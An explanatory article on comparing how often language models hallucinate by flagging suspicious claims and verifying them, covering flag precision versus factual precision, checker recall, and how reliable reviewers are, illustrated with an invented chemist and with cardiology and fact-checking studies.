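# Comparing how often language models hallucinate by checking flagged claims

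## Claims, flags and the two meanings of precision

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text that sometimes contains false statements, which researchers usually call hallucinations. In a long answer, these are mixed in with many true statements and look no different from them. This makes it hard to tell which of two models hallucinates less, because checking every statement is slow and even a careful reader will miss some errors.

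Evaluators can reduce the amount of checking by having an imperfect tool read the outputs first and flag statements that look suspicious. A person or a stronger system then verifies only the flagged statements, and the evaluator compares the models on the confirmed errors. Whether the comparison is correct depends on a few quantities that are easy to confuse, two of which are called "precision".

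Scoring long texts one statement at a time became common after *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) split machine-written biographies into single-fact statements and computed the share that Wikipedia supports. In 2024 SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, extended the method beyond biographies and replaced Wikipedia with Google. A model extracts the statements, runs a series of searches on each one, and decides whether the results support it. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) write in *HalluHard* that extracting and verifying such statements "has become the standard way" to evaluate open-ended text.

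Later tools kept both steps and mostly changed how fast they run and which statements they check. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), VeriScore extracts only statements that evidence could confirm or refute, VeriFastScore extracts and verifies in roughly a single pass of one model, and FaStFact skips searches that look unnecessary. The early test prompts also stayed in use. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* charts GPT-5 models on FActScore and on LongFact, the prompt set that came with SAFE.

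There is less agreement on what to count. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the share of responses that contain any error. An earlier OpenAI chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gave rates per statement and per response, which can differ a lot. For o3, 12.7% of statements were incorrect, while 22.0% of responses contained at least one major incorrect statement.

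### A worked example

Suppose someone asks a model about Ilse Marwick, an invented chemist, and the model writes:

Ilse Marwick grew up in Dundee. She studied chemistry in Glasgow and then worked for a dye maker in Leeds, where she invented a green pigment. The firm patented it in 1952. She married a violinist, retired to Whitby and died in 1989.

A claim is a single statement in a generated text that a reader can judge true or false on its own. This paragraph contains eight claims, two of which are false: Marwick studied in Edinburgh, and the patent dates from 1957.

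A checker is the program, model or person that reads the text first and marks claims as suspicious. Each mark is a flag, and it means that the claim is probably false. A claim without a flag is an accepted claim. Here the checker flags three claims:

| Claim | In fact | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| Marwick grew up in Dundee | true | accepts |
| She studied chemistry in Glasgow | false | accepts |
| She worked for a dye maker in Leeds | true | accepts |
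| She invented a green pigment | true | flags |
| The firm patented the pigment in 1952 | false | flags |
| She married a violinist | true | flags |
| She retired to Whitby | true | accepts |
| She died in 1989 | true | accepts |

Next comes the reviewer, the person or stronger system that verifies each flagged claim against evidence. The reviewer looks up the patent and confirms the error, then finds that Marwick did invent the pigment and did marry a violinist, and clears those two claims. Nobody looks at Glasgow. Sorting the eight claims by what is true and by what the checker did gives a two-by-two table:

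| | False claims | True claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Accepted | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 2 | 6 | 8 |

Most of the vocabulary comes from dividing one number in this table by another.

- The error rate (h) is the share of the model's claims that are false: 2 of 8, or 25%.
- Flag precision (p) is the share of flagged claims that are really false: 1 of 3, or 33%.
- Checker recall (r) is the share of all false claims that the checker flags: 1 of 2, or 50%.
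- The false-alarm rate (f) is the share of true claims that the checker flags by mistake: 2 of 6, or 33%. (It equals flag precision here only by coincidence.)
- The verified error rate (y) is the number of flagged claims confirmed false, divided by all the claims the model made: 1 of 8, or 12.5%.

Other authors often call the false-alarm rate the false-positive rate, and they may report a false-negative rate, which is one minus checker recall. All these figures depend on how the evaluator splits the text into claims. An evaluator who counted "studied chemistry" and "studied in Glasgow" as separate claims would find two errors in nine claims, an error rate of 22%.

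The flag-and-verify procedure produces the verified error rate, y. *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, reports a similar figure. A hallucination detector, Lynx-70B, passes or fails every answer. GPT-5 then re-reads each failed answer and sorts it into one of five categories, of which only two (contradictions and unsupported additions) count as hallucinations. The study's main figure is the number of confirmed failures divided by all 2,989 answers. Apart from using a whole answer as the unit, this is the same measure as y, with a language model as the reviewer.

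### What counts as false

In the example, "false" meant false about the world. Many studies instead count a claim as hallucinated when it conflicts with a supplied document or merely goes beyond it. Researchers usually call a false claim about the world a factuality hallucination and a departure from the source a faithfulness hallucination, as in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026).

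Suppose the user had given the model a short obituary of Marwick that never mentions her husband. The claim "She married a violinist" would then be true but unfaithful. If the obituary misprinted the patent year as 1952, the model's wrong date would be faithful to the obituary.

The definition of hallucination given to a checker can greatly change what it flags. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared a person's judgments of the factual correctness of 900 short answers with language models' judgments of the same answers under different instructions. The most extreme case was GPT-5.4 judging 300 answers by a small model, Mistral-7B, of which the human annotator had accepted 147 as correct. Under a faithfulness-style instruction, GPT-5.4 marked 144 of those 147 as hallucinated, typically because they added a true detail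 missing from the short reference answer. Under an instruction to look for factual errors, it marked only 40 of them, but it missed 17 of the 153 hallucinations, having missed none before. The wording mattered less for Claude Opus 4.7, whose false alarms on the same answers fell from 28 to 24.

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) reserve "hallucination" for output inconsistent with the model's training data or its input, and call correctness against outside sources "factuality". By their definition, a model that repeats a falsehood from its training data does not hallucinate. That distinction matters for repairing a model, but it matters less here, where the aim is to count the false things a reader would come away believing. From this point on, an error therefore means a claim that is false about the world.

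A study of factual error has to judge claims against some source, and being supported by a source is never exactly the same as being true. Min and colleagues say that they ask whether Wikipedia supports a claim, not whether it is true in some global sense. They examined 30 unsupported claims by PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine. Of these, 23% fell into a category of errors that show up only on reading the entire page, often because the page omits a fact it should mention. Another 10% were annotators' mistakes, typically where the supporting information was not on the subject's own page. Fan and colleagues' measure is further from factual error. They require models to cite sources, and count a claim as hallucinated if the citation is wrong or the cited work does not contain the claim, so a true statement with a bad citation counts against the model.

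### Two precisions and two recalls

Precision is the share of selected items that are of the wanted kind, and recall is the share of all items of that kind that were selected. The terms can be confusing here because they can apply either to the claims a model writes or to the claims a checker flags. The model's precision is the share of its claims that are true, while the checker's precision is the share of its flagged claims that are false.

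| Measure | Share of | Which | Marwick example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | the text's claims | are true | 6 of 8, 75% |
| Flag precision | the checker's flags | fall on false claims | 1 of 3, 33% |
| Factual recall | the relevant facts | the text includes | 4 of 10, 40% |
| Checker recall | the text's false claims | the checker flags | 1 of 2, 50% |

Factual precision is a property of the text, equal to one minus the error rate, so higher is better for the model. Published figures usually measure the share of claims that are supported rather than the share that are true. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) write it as P = S/T, where T is the number of claims in a response and S is the number that the evidence supports.

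The substitution can make a large difference. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) sorts claims into supported, contradicted and not supported, and counts only the supported ones as successes. None of its six models scored above 14.1% on biographies. In every test, the largest group was claims that the retrieved evidence neither supported nor contradicted, so a score of 14% does not mean that 86% of the claims were false. A true claim also raises the score even if it has nothing to do with the question. When Amatya and colleagues filtered out such claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every training method that produced long answers.

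Flag precision depends on both the checker and the text it checks. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) measured it in a setting much like the Marwick example. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions, and a cheaper model compared each claim with passages from European treatment guidelines. The researchers reviewed all 606 flags by hand, and a practising doctor confirmed the errors. Only 284 flags, or 47%, marked real errors. In 235 cases the claim agreed with the guideline and the checker had misjudged it. The remaining 87 flags arose because claims were judged against the guideline text. Of those claims, 50 were correct according to another source and 37 followed a different version of the guideline.

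Running different checkers on the same text shows how much flag precision depends on the checker. Masimov and colleagues ran their checker on identical answers with four ways of finding guideline passages, and flag precision ranged from 44.7% to 50.6%. With about 150 flags per set-up, chance could explain a gap of that size. Differences between checkers built on different models can be much larger. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), five models judged the same answers from an AI dental hygiene coach. On one version of the coach, GPT-6.1 Sol flagged roughly a fifth of the answers for hallucination and Granite-4.2-30B flagged 3.5%. The share of a judge's flags that at least one other judge also raised ranged from 68% to 96%. Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than verification, though, and without expert labels the study could not determine whether GPT-6.1 Sol was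 over-flagging or catching errors that the others missed.

Flag precision also depends on the text being checked. In *MAM-AI*, the detector's precision ranged from 0.36 to 0.57, depending on which arm of the study the answers came from. Precision can vary like this even when the checker stays the same. Suppose the checker from the Marwick example is given a worse paragraph, with six false claims and six true ones, and again catches half of the false claims and flags a third of the true ones. It now raises three correct flags and two mistaken ones. Its flag precision rises from 33% to 60% because the paragraph has three times as many false claims and the same number of true ones.

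The two precisions can therefore move in opposite directions. Between the two paragraphs, factual precision fell from 75% to 50% while flag precision rose. A reader who sees "precision: 60%" in a hallucination study needs to know which precision is meant before judging whether the number is good for the model, or whether it measures the model at all.

The two recalls also measure unrelated things. Factual recall is the share of the facts belonging in a text that the text actually contains, so measuring it requires a list of relevant facts from outside the text. Jafari and colleagues build this list from retrieved documents and compute the share that the response covers, while other evaluations use a target number of facts instead. Suppose a good short biography of Marwick should include ten facts, and the paragraph has four of them: Dundee, the dye maker, the pigment and the year of death.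 It gets two of the other six wrong (the university and the patent date) and omits the remaining four. The violinist and Whitby are true but not on the list, so they raise factual precision but not factual recall.

A text can score well on one and badly on the other. Min and colleagues give the example of a generated biography of Mary I of England whose statements are nearly all accurate, but which never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. A checker would not flag that omission, because it reads only the claims that are present. Checker recall is the share of false claims in the text that the checker found.

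All of these numbers can be calculated in the Marwick example because it specifies which claims are true. A real evaluator who has reviewed the three flags knows only that one was right and two were wrong, which is the first row of the two-by-two table. That is enough to calculate flag precision and, with a count of all the claims, the verified error rate. The error rate, checker recall, the false-alarm rate and factual precision also depend on how many of the five accepted claims are false, and finding that out requires checking those claims too.

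## Why nobody can find every error in a long text

The Marwick paragraph has only five accepted claims, so an evaluator could look them all up. This soon stops working with real outputs, which contain too many claims, most of them true. Some claims have no source that could settle them, and reviewers overlook errors even in text they have read closely. Money and better tools can deal with the number of claims, but they help much less with claims that no source settles, and they cannot show that a list of errors is complete.

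### The number of claims

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models*, tested SAFE on 16,011 facts that people had already labelled for FActScore. These came from 496 biographies, about 32 facts in each. At that rate, comparing two models on 500 responses each means checking 32,000 facts. If a reviewer needs five minutes to find a source for a fact, read it and decide whether it supports the fact, the comparison takes about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. The five minutes is only illustrative. At one minute per fact the total would be about 530 hours, and at fifteen minutes, which may be closer for medicine or law, it would be 8,000 hours.

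This limit applies mainly to human checking. Wei and colleagues found SAFE 20 times cheaper than crowdworkers, and OpenAI now uses a model with web access to grade its models' responses for factual errors. An evaluator can therefore get a verdict on every claim, though not necessarily a correct one. SAFE agreed with the human labels on 72.0% of the facts. In a random sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right four times as often as the crowdworkers. If that ratio holds for all the disagreements, and one side is right each time, SAFE was wrong on about 6% of the facts and the crowdworkers on about 22%. Some of this gap is probably due to their sources, since the crowdworkers used Wikipedia and SAFE used Google. A grader that misjudges 6% of claims is still an imprecise way to measure a model that gets 1% or 2% of them wrong.

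### How rare errors have become

A reviewer spends more time confirming true statements when the model is better. If each claim takes five minutes to check, finding an error takes 20 minutes on average when one claim in four is false, as in the Marwick paragraph, and more than eight hours when one in a hundred is false.

Some published rates are already that low. OpenAI's production-traffic chart shows that 12.7% of o3's claims were incorrect, against 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking. Aigazine, a news site, reports that OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.2 gives rates of 0.8% for that model and 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking. The difference between 4.5% and 1.1% for the same model suggests that the prompts and the grading can affect the rate as much as a new generation of model does.

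OpenAI's 2026 documents mostly describe progress as reductions from one model to the next. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), the company found that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions about subjects such as medicine, law and finance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for its August models, reports a further reduction of roughly 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two reductions compound, about a fifth of the errors remain. The prompts are also deliberately hard. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI says it expects error rates to be much higher on conversations flagged by users than in ordinary use.

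An evaluator who only wants to compare two error rates could check a random sample of claims, but rare errors require a big one. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates h₁ and h₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of claims needed per model is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × [h₁(1 − h₁) + h₂(1 − h₂)] / (h₁ − h₂)²

Distinguishing hallucination rates of 1.1% and 0.8% requires checking about 16,400 claims from each model, even if the claims are independent. At five minutes per claim, checking them all would take about 2,700 hours.

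Automatic verdicts are also less trustworthy when errors are rare. Suppose a grader catches every false claim but also marks 2% of the true ones as false. In 1,000 claims of which 127 are false (o3's rate), it marks those 127 and about 17 true claims. If only 8 are false, it marks those 8 and about 20 true claims, so most of its marks are wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the rate of fabricated facts in simulated ChatGPT conversations as very low and reports that the judge for that category has lower precision.

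Errors are common in some specialised material, however. In the cardiology study by Masimov and colleagues, reviewers confirmed 284 errors in 160 answers by GPT-5.4, counting only those the checker had flagged. A reviewer who reads everything in such material will find errors often, and the main obstacle to finding them all is the number of claims.

### Claims that no source settles

More time does not help a reviewer when no record exists to check. Suppose the model had written that Marwick kept bees. Perhaps nobody ever recorded whether she did, so a reviewer who finds no mention of it after an hour has learned very little. Failing to find support for a claim is strong evidence against it only where the record should be complete. If the model had written that Marwick won a Nobel Prize, her absence from the list of laureates would show that the claim was false.

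Other claims are easy to refute and hard to confirm. One earlier pigment patent by another woman in Leeds would disprove the claim that Marwick was the first woman there to patent a pigment. Confirming the claim means checking who filed every earlier pigment patent.

A grader with only two verdicts doesn't separate false claims from claims that can't be settled. SAFE rates each fact as supported or not supported, so a claim about a hobby that no source records counts against a model as much as a wrong patent date. The number of unsettled claims can be large, as it was in the tests by Jafari and colleagues.

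Adding an "undecided" verdict avoids this, but it turns the error rate into a range. If a reviewer finds 10 false claims in 1,000 and cannot decide on another 30, the error rate is between 1% and 4%. When two models' ranges overlap, the evaluator cannot rank them without assuming something about the undecided claims. Checking only flagged claims reduces the number of undecided claims but does not eliminate them.

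### Incomplete lists of errors

Even if every claim had a source and a reviewer had time to check them all, the reviewer would still miss some errors. These missed errors matter most for checker recall, because an evaluator can count only the false claims that somebody has found.

In the Marwick paragraph, the checker caught the patent date and missed Glasgow, so its recall is 50%. If the person compiling the list of errors also misses Glasgow, the measured recall is 1 of 1, or 100%. The evaluator will then count a better checker's correct flag on Glasgow as a false alarm.

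In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) measured how much one such list had missed. They started with 1,650 summaries that earlier annotators had compared with their source documents, and turned the annotators' explanations into descriptions of 1,627 separate errors. They then asked a language model to propose further errors, telling it to suggest too many rather than too few, and reviewed the proposals by hand. This increased the list to 2,131 errors. Of the 500 summaries that the earlier annotators had judged consistent, 128 contained errors.

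The first list therefore held about 76% of the errors now known, and a perfect checker scored against it would have seemed to raise about 500 false alarms. The 76% is not an estimate of what careful people can achieve, because the earlier annotators were explaining problems so that someone could revise the summaries and did not need to find every error. Peisakhovsky and colleagues acknowledge that the longer list may also be incomplete. Since a language model proposed the additions, the errors still missing are probably ones that language models tend to overlook. A checker built on a similar model would then look better than it is.

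They used this list to test how well models locate individual errors, a task called error localisation. Researchers often summarise the result as F1, which combines precision (p) and recall (r) as 2pr/(p + r) and is high only when both are high. The table shows the best result from this test alongside results from a study of newspaper articles.

| Study | Task | Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 |
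|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peisakhovsky and colleagues | describe each error in a summary | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66% | 67% | 67% |
| Nikkei study | mark the wrong words in an article | GPT-5.4 | 78.7% | 38.8% | 52.0% |
| Nikkei study | pick out the sentences with errors | GPT-5.4 | 41.7% | 46.1% | 43.8% |

The result for summaries is from a 2024 model and probably understates how many false claims such a checker would catch. Models most often missed details that were true but did not appear in the source document, which are errors of faithfulness rather than fact. When annotators replaced such details with similar but wrong ones, the checker caught 88.1% of the replacements.

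In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) took a different approach to the incomplete list of errors by making most of the errors themselves. They replaced names, dates, numbers, units and other words in articles from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei with wrong ones, then asked GPT-5.4 to find the changes without any outside source. It missed about three in five of the wrong words. It did best where the surrounding text revealed the error and much worse where finding it required knowledge of the world, so a checker with a search engine would probably do better.

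GPT-5.4's word-level F1 fell to 16.9% on real errors, a set of 147 mistakes that Nikkei had printed and later corrected. Part of this drop may come from the list of errors again being incomplete, because a flag on a real mistake that Nikkei never noticed would count as a false alarm. Nikkei's staff had also missed all 147 mistakes before publication.

Annotation projects occasionally rate completeness separately from accuracy. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and o3 mark errors in solutions to maths, science and coding problems. People then scored the marks from 1 to 5 for accuracy (whether the marked passages really contained errors) and completeness (whether the marks covered the major errors). For maths and science, accuracy averaged 4.69 and completeness 4.57. For code, accuracy was lower than completeness,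 at 4.40 against 4.69, which the researchers attributed to unclear boundaries between marked and unmarked code. These scores are high, but raters can deduct points only for omissions they notice, so an error that both the models and the raters missed would not lower the completeness score.

In maths, a wrong final answer can reveal that a list of the errors in a solution is incomplete. While preparing training data, Min, Pang and colleagues discarded solutions when the final answer was wrong but none of the four models reading the solution had found a mistake. A biography has no final answer, so there is usually no such sign that an error has been missed.

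### Where a full check is possible

The argument that nobody can find every error is much weaker when the reference is short and closed. A reviewer comparing a one-paragraph summary with a two-page document does not have to search for anything, and any claim the document neither states nor implies is unsupported by definition. Citation lists are similar. At five minutes each, one person can check in an afternoon whether all 30 works in a list exist, although checking that each work supports the sentence citing it takes longer. In these cases, an evaluator should check everything and report recall as well as flag precision.

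Even with the whole source document in front of them, people cannot always decide whether something is an error. Peisakhovsky and colleagues annotated 150 of their summaries twice and got the same answer 88% of the time. They also dropped 181 of 1,586 summaries, about 11%, because they could not decide whether a proposed error was real. Recall measured on such a benchmark therefore covers only the cases that people could decide.

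For long, open-ended answers, the premise holds in a limited sense. People and programs can find many of the errors, possibly most, but they cannot show that they have found them all. They can still estimate recall, for instance by checking a sample of accepted claims or by planting errors. Evaluators therefore have a good reason to compare models on confirmed errors instead of waiting for a complete list. However, the missed errors may still be numerous, and the checker may miss a larger share of one model's errors than of another's.

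## Whether reviewers can judge flagged claims correctly

A reviewer has an easier task than someone who reads a text looking for errors, because the checker has already picked out a claim and the reviewer only has to decide whether it is false. In the Marwick paragraph, this meant looking up a patent, a pigment and a marriage. Flag precision and the verified error rate both depend on these decisions, so a reviewer who often gets them wrong can make a comparison unreliable even if the checker works well.

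Most studies treat the reviewer's verdict as the truth, which makes it hard to measure how often reviewers are wrong. In some studies, a second person or model judged the same claims, and a few mixed in claims with known answers without telling reviewers which ones they were. The results suggest that reviewers are fairly reliable when given the relevant evidence, but much less so when the material is specialised and they must find the evidence themselves.

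### The audit of the cardiology flags

The cardiology study by Masimov and colleagues shows how much the result can depend on the reviewers. GPT-5.4 answered each of the 160 questions from memory, in six or seven sentences. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answers into claims. A search retrieved the five guideline passages closest to each claim, and GPT-4.1-mini used them to judge whether the claim was supported, refuted or unverifiable. Only refuted claims were flagged.

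The researchers did three runs, each with all four of the search methods mentioned earlier:

| What the search could return | Flags | Real errors | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tables and sections | 141 | 63 | 44.7% |
| Smaller passages, such as single recommendations | 154 | 72 | 46.8% |
| Smaller passages from the right guideline | 157 | 71 | 45.2% |
| Smaller passages from the right section of it | 154 | 78 | 50.6% |
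| Total | 606 | 284 | 46.9% |

Of the other 322 flags, 235 were checker mistakes, 50 were claims that a different source supported, and 37 were claims that followed another version of the guideline. Counting every flag as an error would have roughly doubled the researchers' error count.

Most of the real errors were close to what the guideline says. In 42% of them, the model gave a wrong number, such as a cut-off or a dose. In another 24%, it misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation, for instance by writing that a treatment "is recommended" where the guideline says it "should be considered". In only 10%, it attributed something to a part of the guideline that does not contain it. To judge such claims, a reviewer has to compare their wording closely with the guideline's and check that the passage applies to the same patients.

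The researchers' own labels may be wrong. Many flags fell on the same claim in different runs or searches, so the 606 flags cover only 160 distinct claims. The researchers sorted these into the four categories, and a practising internist then reviewed the 62 they had labelled as real errors. The internist moved three of them to the different-source category. Nobody with medical training reviewed the other 98 claims, so the review could lower the flag precision but not raise it. Because the study had only one clinical reviewer, there is also no way to tell how often another doctor would have agreed.

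Masimov and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 judge all 606 flags again, with the same instructions and the same passages. It confirmed 234 of the 284 real errors. However, it also sided with the checker on 113 of the 235 supposed checker mistakes. Flag precision changes a lot depending on whose verdict counts:

| What counts as a real error | Flags | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|
| Only errors that both the researchers and GPT-5.4 confirmed | 234 | 39% |
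| The researchers' labels | 284 | 47% |
| The researchers' labels plus the 37 version mismatches | 321 | 53% |
| The researchers' labels plus the 113 disputed checker mistakes | 397 | 66% |

The 39% figure is probably too low, because a model's judgment overrode a doctor's on 50 flags. That model, GPT-5.4, had also written the answers, so it may have repeated some of its own mistakes when judging them.

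The 66% figure is probably too high, because both models saw the same five passages, and a passage about the wrong group of patients could mislead both. This explanation has some support, since GPT-5.4 declined to confirm 52% of the supposed checker mistakes overall, but 69% when the passages came from the right section of the guideline. Even so, some of the 113 may be real errors, and Masimov and colleagues list them as cases to re-examine. The true precision is therefore more likely above 47% than below it.

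### How often other reviewers were right

Wei and colleagues re-examined 100 of the roughly 4,500 facts on which SAFE and the crowdworkers disagreed, and found SAFE correct in about four-fifths of them. With a sample this small, chance could shift that share by about eight percentage points either way, but SAFE would still be correct more often than the crowdworkers.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a similar check of the model that graded ChatGPT answers. People independently judged claims the grader had extracted and agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did. The system card gives no figure for how often this happened.

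These results make it hard to treat one person's verdict as the truth, but they do not show that the models' verdicts were accurate. Wei and colleagues and OpenAI re-examined only disagreements, so they would have missed any mistake that the person and the model shared. Both were also testing tools they had built.

Claims with known answers avoid the first problem. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health and control theory, and each judged claims from AI-written research reports on their own questions. The researchers hid 143 test claims among these, after altering 120 of the 143 to make them unsupported. The specialists knew that hidden tests would affect their pay, yet they judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Rejecting every test claim would have scored 84%, so they must have accepted many of the altered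 ones.

The specialists then judged the claims again in three more rounds. In each round they saw the verdicts and reasoning of a stronger checker and decided whether to change their minds. Their accuracy rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%, which still left them wrong about one test claim in eleven. Some of the gain may come from spending more time on the same claims, but the result supports the idea behind checking flagged claims, since people judged much better when they had a specific objection to test.

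How often reviewers agree gives a rougher idea of their reliability. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators agreed on 87.8% of 49 claims in a test of their instructions.

Agreement was higher still when the reviewers did not have to search. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, collected 1,913 claims from models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. To test their labels, they gave two new annotators 50 of the claims, along with the passages the original verdicts were based on. All three sets of labels matched on 94% of the 50. This shows that people interpret the same passage in the same way, but the test did not check whether the original annotators had found the right passage.

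Flagged claims are probably harder to agree on than ordinary ones. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and found 344 where a language model had made a plausible argument against the existing label. Two people reviewed each of these, taking about four minutes per example, and at first agreed on only 52.4%. After further review, the researchers concluded that the existing label was wrong in 117 cases, the model was wrong in 68, and the remaining 159 were too ambiguous to settle. A flag is also an objection to a claim, so reviewers of flags should expect a fair number of ambiguous cases.

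When Seo and colleagues fixed the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, the ranking of checkers also changed. MiniCheck, a specialised checker, fell from second place to fifth as OpenAI's o1 and two other larger models overtook it.

In two other studies from 2026, reviewers confirmed a much larger share of the flags than in the cardiology study:

- In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026), reviewers confirmed 188 of 200 refuted claims, or 94%. They judged the claims against a fixed set of evidence, which probably made the task easier. This figure needs some caution, because the paper's account of a related audit still contains unfilled placeholders where numbers should be.
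- In *GANDR* (2026), a study of AI-written legal answers, two annotators with legal training judged 148 statements without seeing the checker's verdicts. They agreed that something was wrong with 80% of the statements it had flagged. Both annotators worked on the project, so they may have shared its expectations.

A small number of flags may remain undecided even when the evidence is good. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a filter flagged cybersecurity exam questions when at least half of the models tested chose the same answer and it differed from the answer key. GPT-5.4 then searched authoritative sources to check whether the key was mistaken. Two people reviewed 50 of its decisions and confirmed 46. Two of the other four were errors, and the reviewers could not settle the remaining two from the sources GPT-5.4 had cited.

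### Context, dates and conflicting sources

Some reviewing mistakes come from how an evaluator presents the claim. Splitting a text into claims can remove context needed to understand them. A reviewer can't check "The firm patented it in 1952" without knowing the firm and the invention. Seo and colleagues found the statement "This is not considered overpopulation" in a benchmark, with nothing to show what "this" was. They used a language model to filter out statements that nobody could verify as written, and it removed about 42% of their examples.

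A claim can also leave out the place it applies to. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact graded several chatbots' answers to 22 questions. Some chatbots presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A reviewer cannot judge the claim "Prescriptions are free" without knowing which part of the country the user asked about.

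The remedy is to rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, and to show the reviewer the question and the full answer. This works less well when the reviewer is a small language model. When Niwa and colleagues added the question and answer, the share of claims accepted by one open model, LLM-jp-4, rose from 54% to 93%. Its instructions were to use the extra text only to work out what the claim referred to, but it seems to have treated the answer as evidence for the claims in it. The acceptance rates of GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 changed much less.

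A true claim can also become false before a reviewer checks it. Niwa and colleagues estimate that the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time, for example because a company or regulator changes its policy. They therefore attached a date to every verdict and used only evidence available by that date. An evaluator comparing models should do the same and save a copy of the source. Otherwise, a model whose answers wait longer for review may seem to make more errors.

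Models sometimes present outdated information as current. Full Fact found several examples, and the 37 version mismatches in the cardiology study may include more. If the user asked about current rules, an answer based on superseded ones is false, even though it was once correct. The evaluator should decide how to count such answers before the review starts, because the choice can affect the result. Counting them as false would raise flag precision in the cardiology study from 47% to as much as 53%.

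Sources can also contradict each other at the same time. Suppose an obituary dates the firm's patent on Marwick's pigment to 1952, while the patent register dates it to 1957. Two reviewers who each stop at the first source they find will reach opposite verdicts if one finds the obituary and the other finds the register. The 50 different-source flags in the cardiology study arose in a similar way, and GPT-5.4 agreed with the checker on 21 of them.

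Evaluators can reduce this problem by ranking the acceptable sources in advance, so that the patent register outranks the obituary. Niwa and colleagues accepted evidence only from a list of 1,397 web domains, mostly those of public bodies, companies and news organisations. They left out two fact-checking sites because these might have revealed the verdict. Three annotators saw the same pages for each claim, and a majority vote settled cases where one found support and another found a contradiction. The process cost about $7.50 per claim, so reviewing the 606 cardiology flags at that price would cost about $4,500, or $1,200 if reviewers judged each of the 160 distinct claims once.

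### Incomplete reading and missing evidence

A reviewer may find the right source but read too little of it to judge the claim correctly. For example, a search result might show the words "Marwick was offered a place to study chemistry at Glasgow", while the next sentence of the article says that she chose Edinburgh. A reviewer who reads only the search result will wrongly accept the claim that she studied at Glasgow.

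Automatic reviewers make this kind of mistake often. Huang and colleagues tested several on claims from research reports, all using GPT-4.1. SAFE, which judges from short search extracts, rejected about 59% of the claims that the specialists had accepted. GPT-Researcher, which gathers more material, rejected only about 1%. But a third of the claims it accepted were unsupported, and it had often accepted them because it found text on the same topic that did not back up the claim.

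Huang and colleagues' own tool, DeepFact-Eval, asks follow-up questions about each document it finds. It judged 83.4% of the claims correctly, against 55.9% for SAFE. The comparison somewhat favours DeepFact-Eval, because the specialists had revised their labels after reading its arguments. Still, the gap is large, and DeepFact-Eval's closer reading plausibly explains much of it.

Human reviewers can guard against the same mistake by copying the passage that decides each verdict and reading the text around it. A colleague can then quickly check a sample of the verdicts. But to find out whether reviewers are missing better passages, the colleague needs to search again without seeing the first reviewer's source.

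When no source settles a claim, treating "not found" as "false" can greatly inflate the number of errors. In Niwa and colleagues' data, annotators could test 1,738 claims against evidence. Of these, they found 250 (14%) false and could not settle another 559. Counting the unsettled claims as false would have raised the error rate to 47%. The annotators nearly always had pages to read, but the pages did not settle these claims.

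A reviewer should therefore confirm a flag only after finding evidence against the claim. OpenAI's instructions for grading GPT-5 on public test prompts included a third verdict, "unsure", for undecided cases. When several people review a flag, one who finds evidence should usually outweigh others who find none. Niwa and colleagues used this rule, but it lets one person who misreads a source overrule two who were rightly unsure.

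However, requiring evidence favours models that invent details too obscure for anyone to refute, such as Marwick's beekeeping. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of undecided flags for each model. If one model has many more than the other, counting only confirmed errors may miss a difference between them.

### Anchoring, unclear instructions and severity

A flag marks a claim as a possible error, which may influence the reviewer's verdict. Ding, Botzer and Weninger (2021), in *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth*, paid crowdworkers to check links between names in a text and Wikipedia pages. The workers accepted nearly all the links, whether software or people had made them. Ding and colleagues relate this to the default effect, people's tendency to go along with an option already in front of them. Many of the links were probably good enough to accept anyway.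 The same tendency would lead reviewers to count too many flagged claims as errors.

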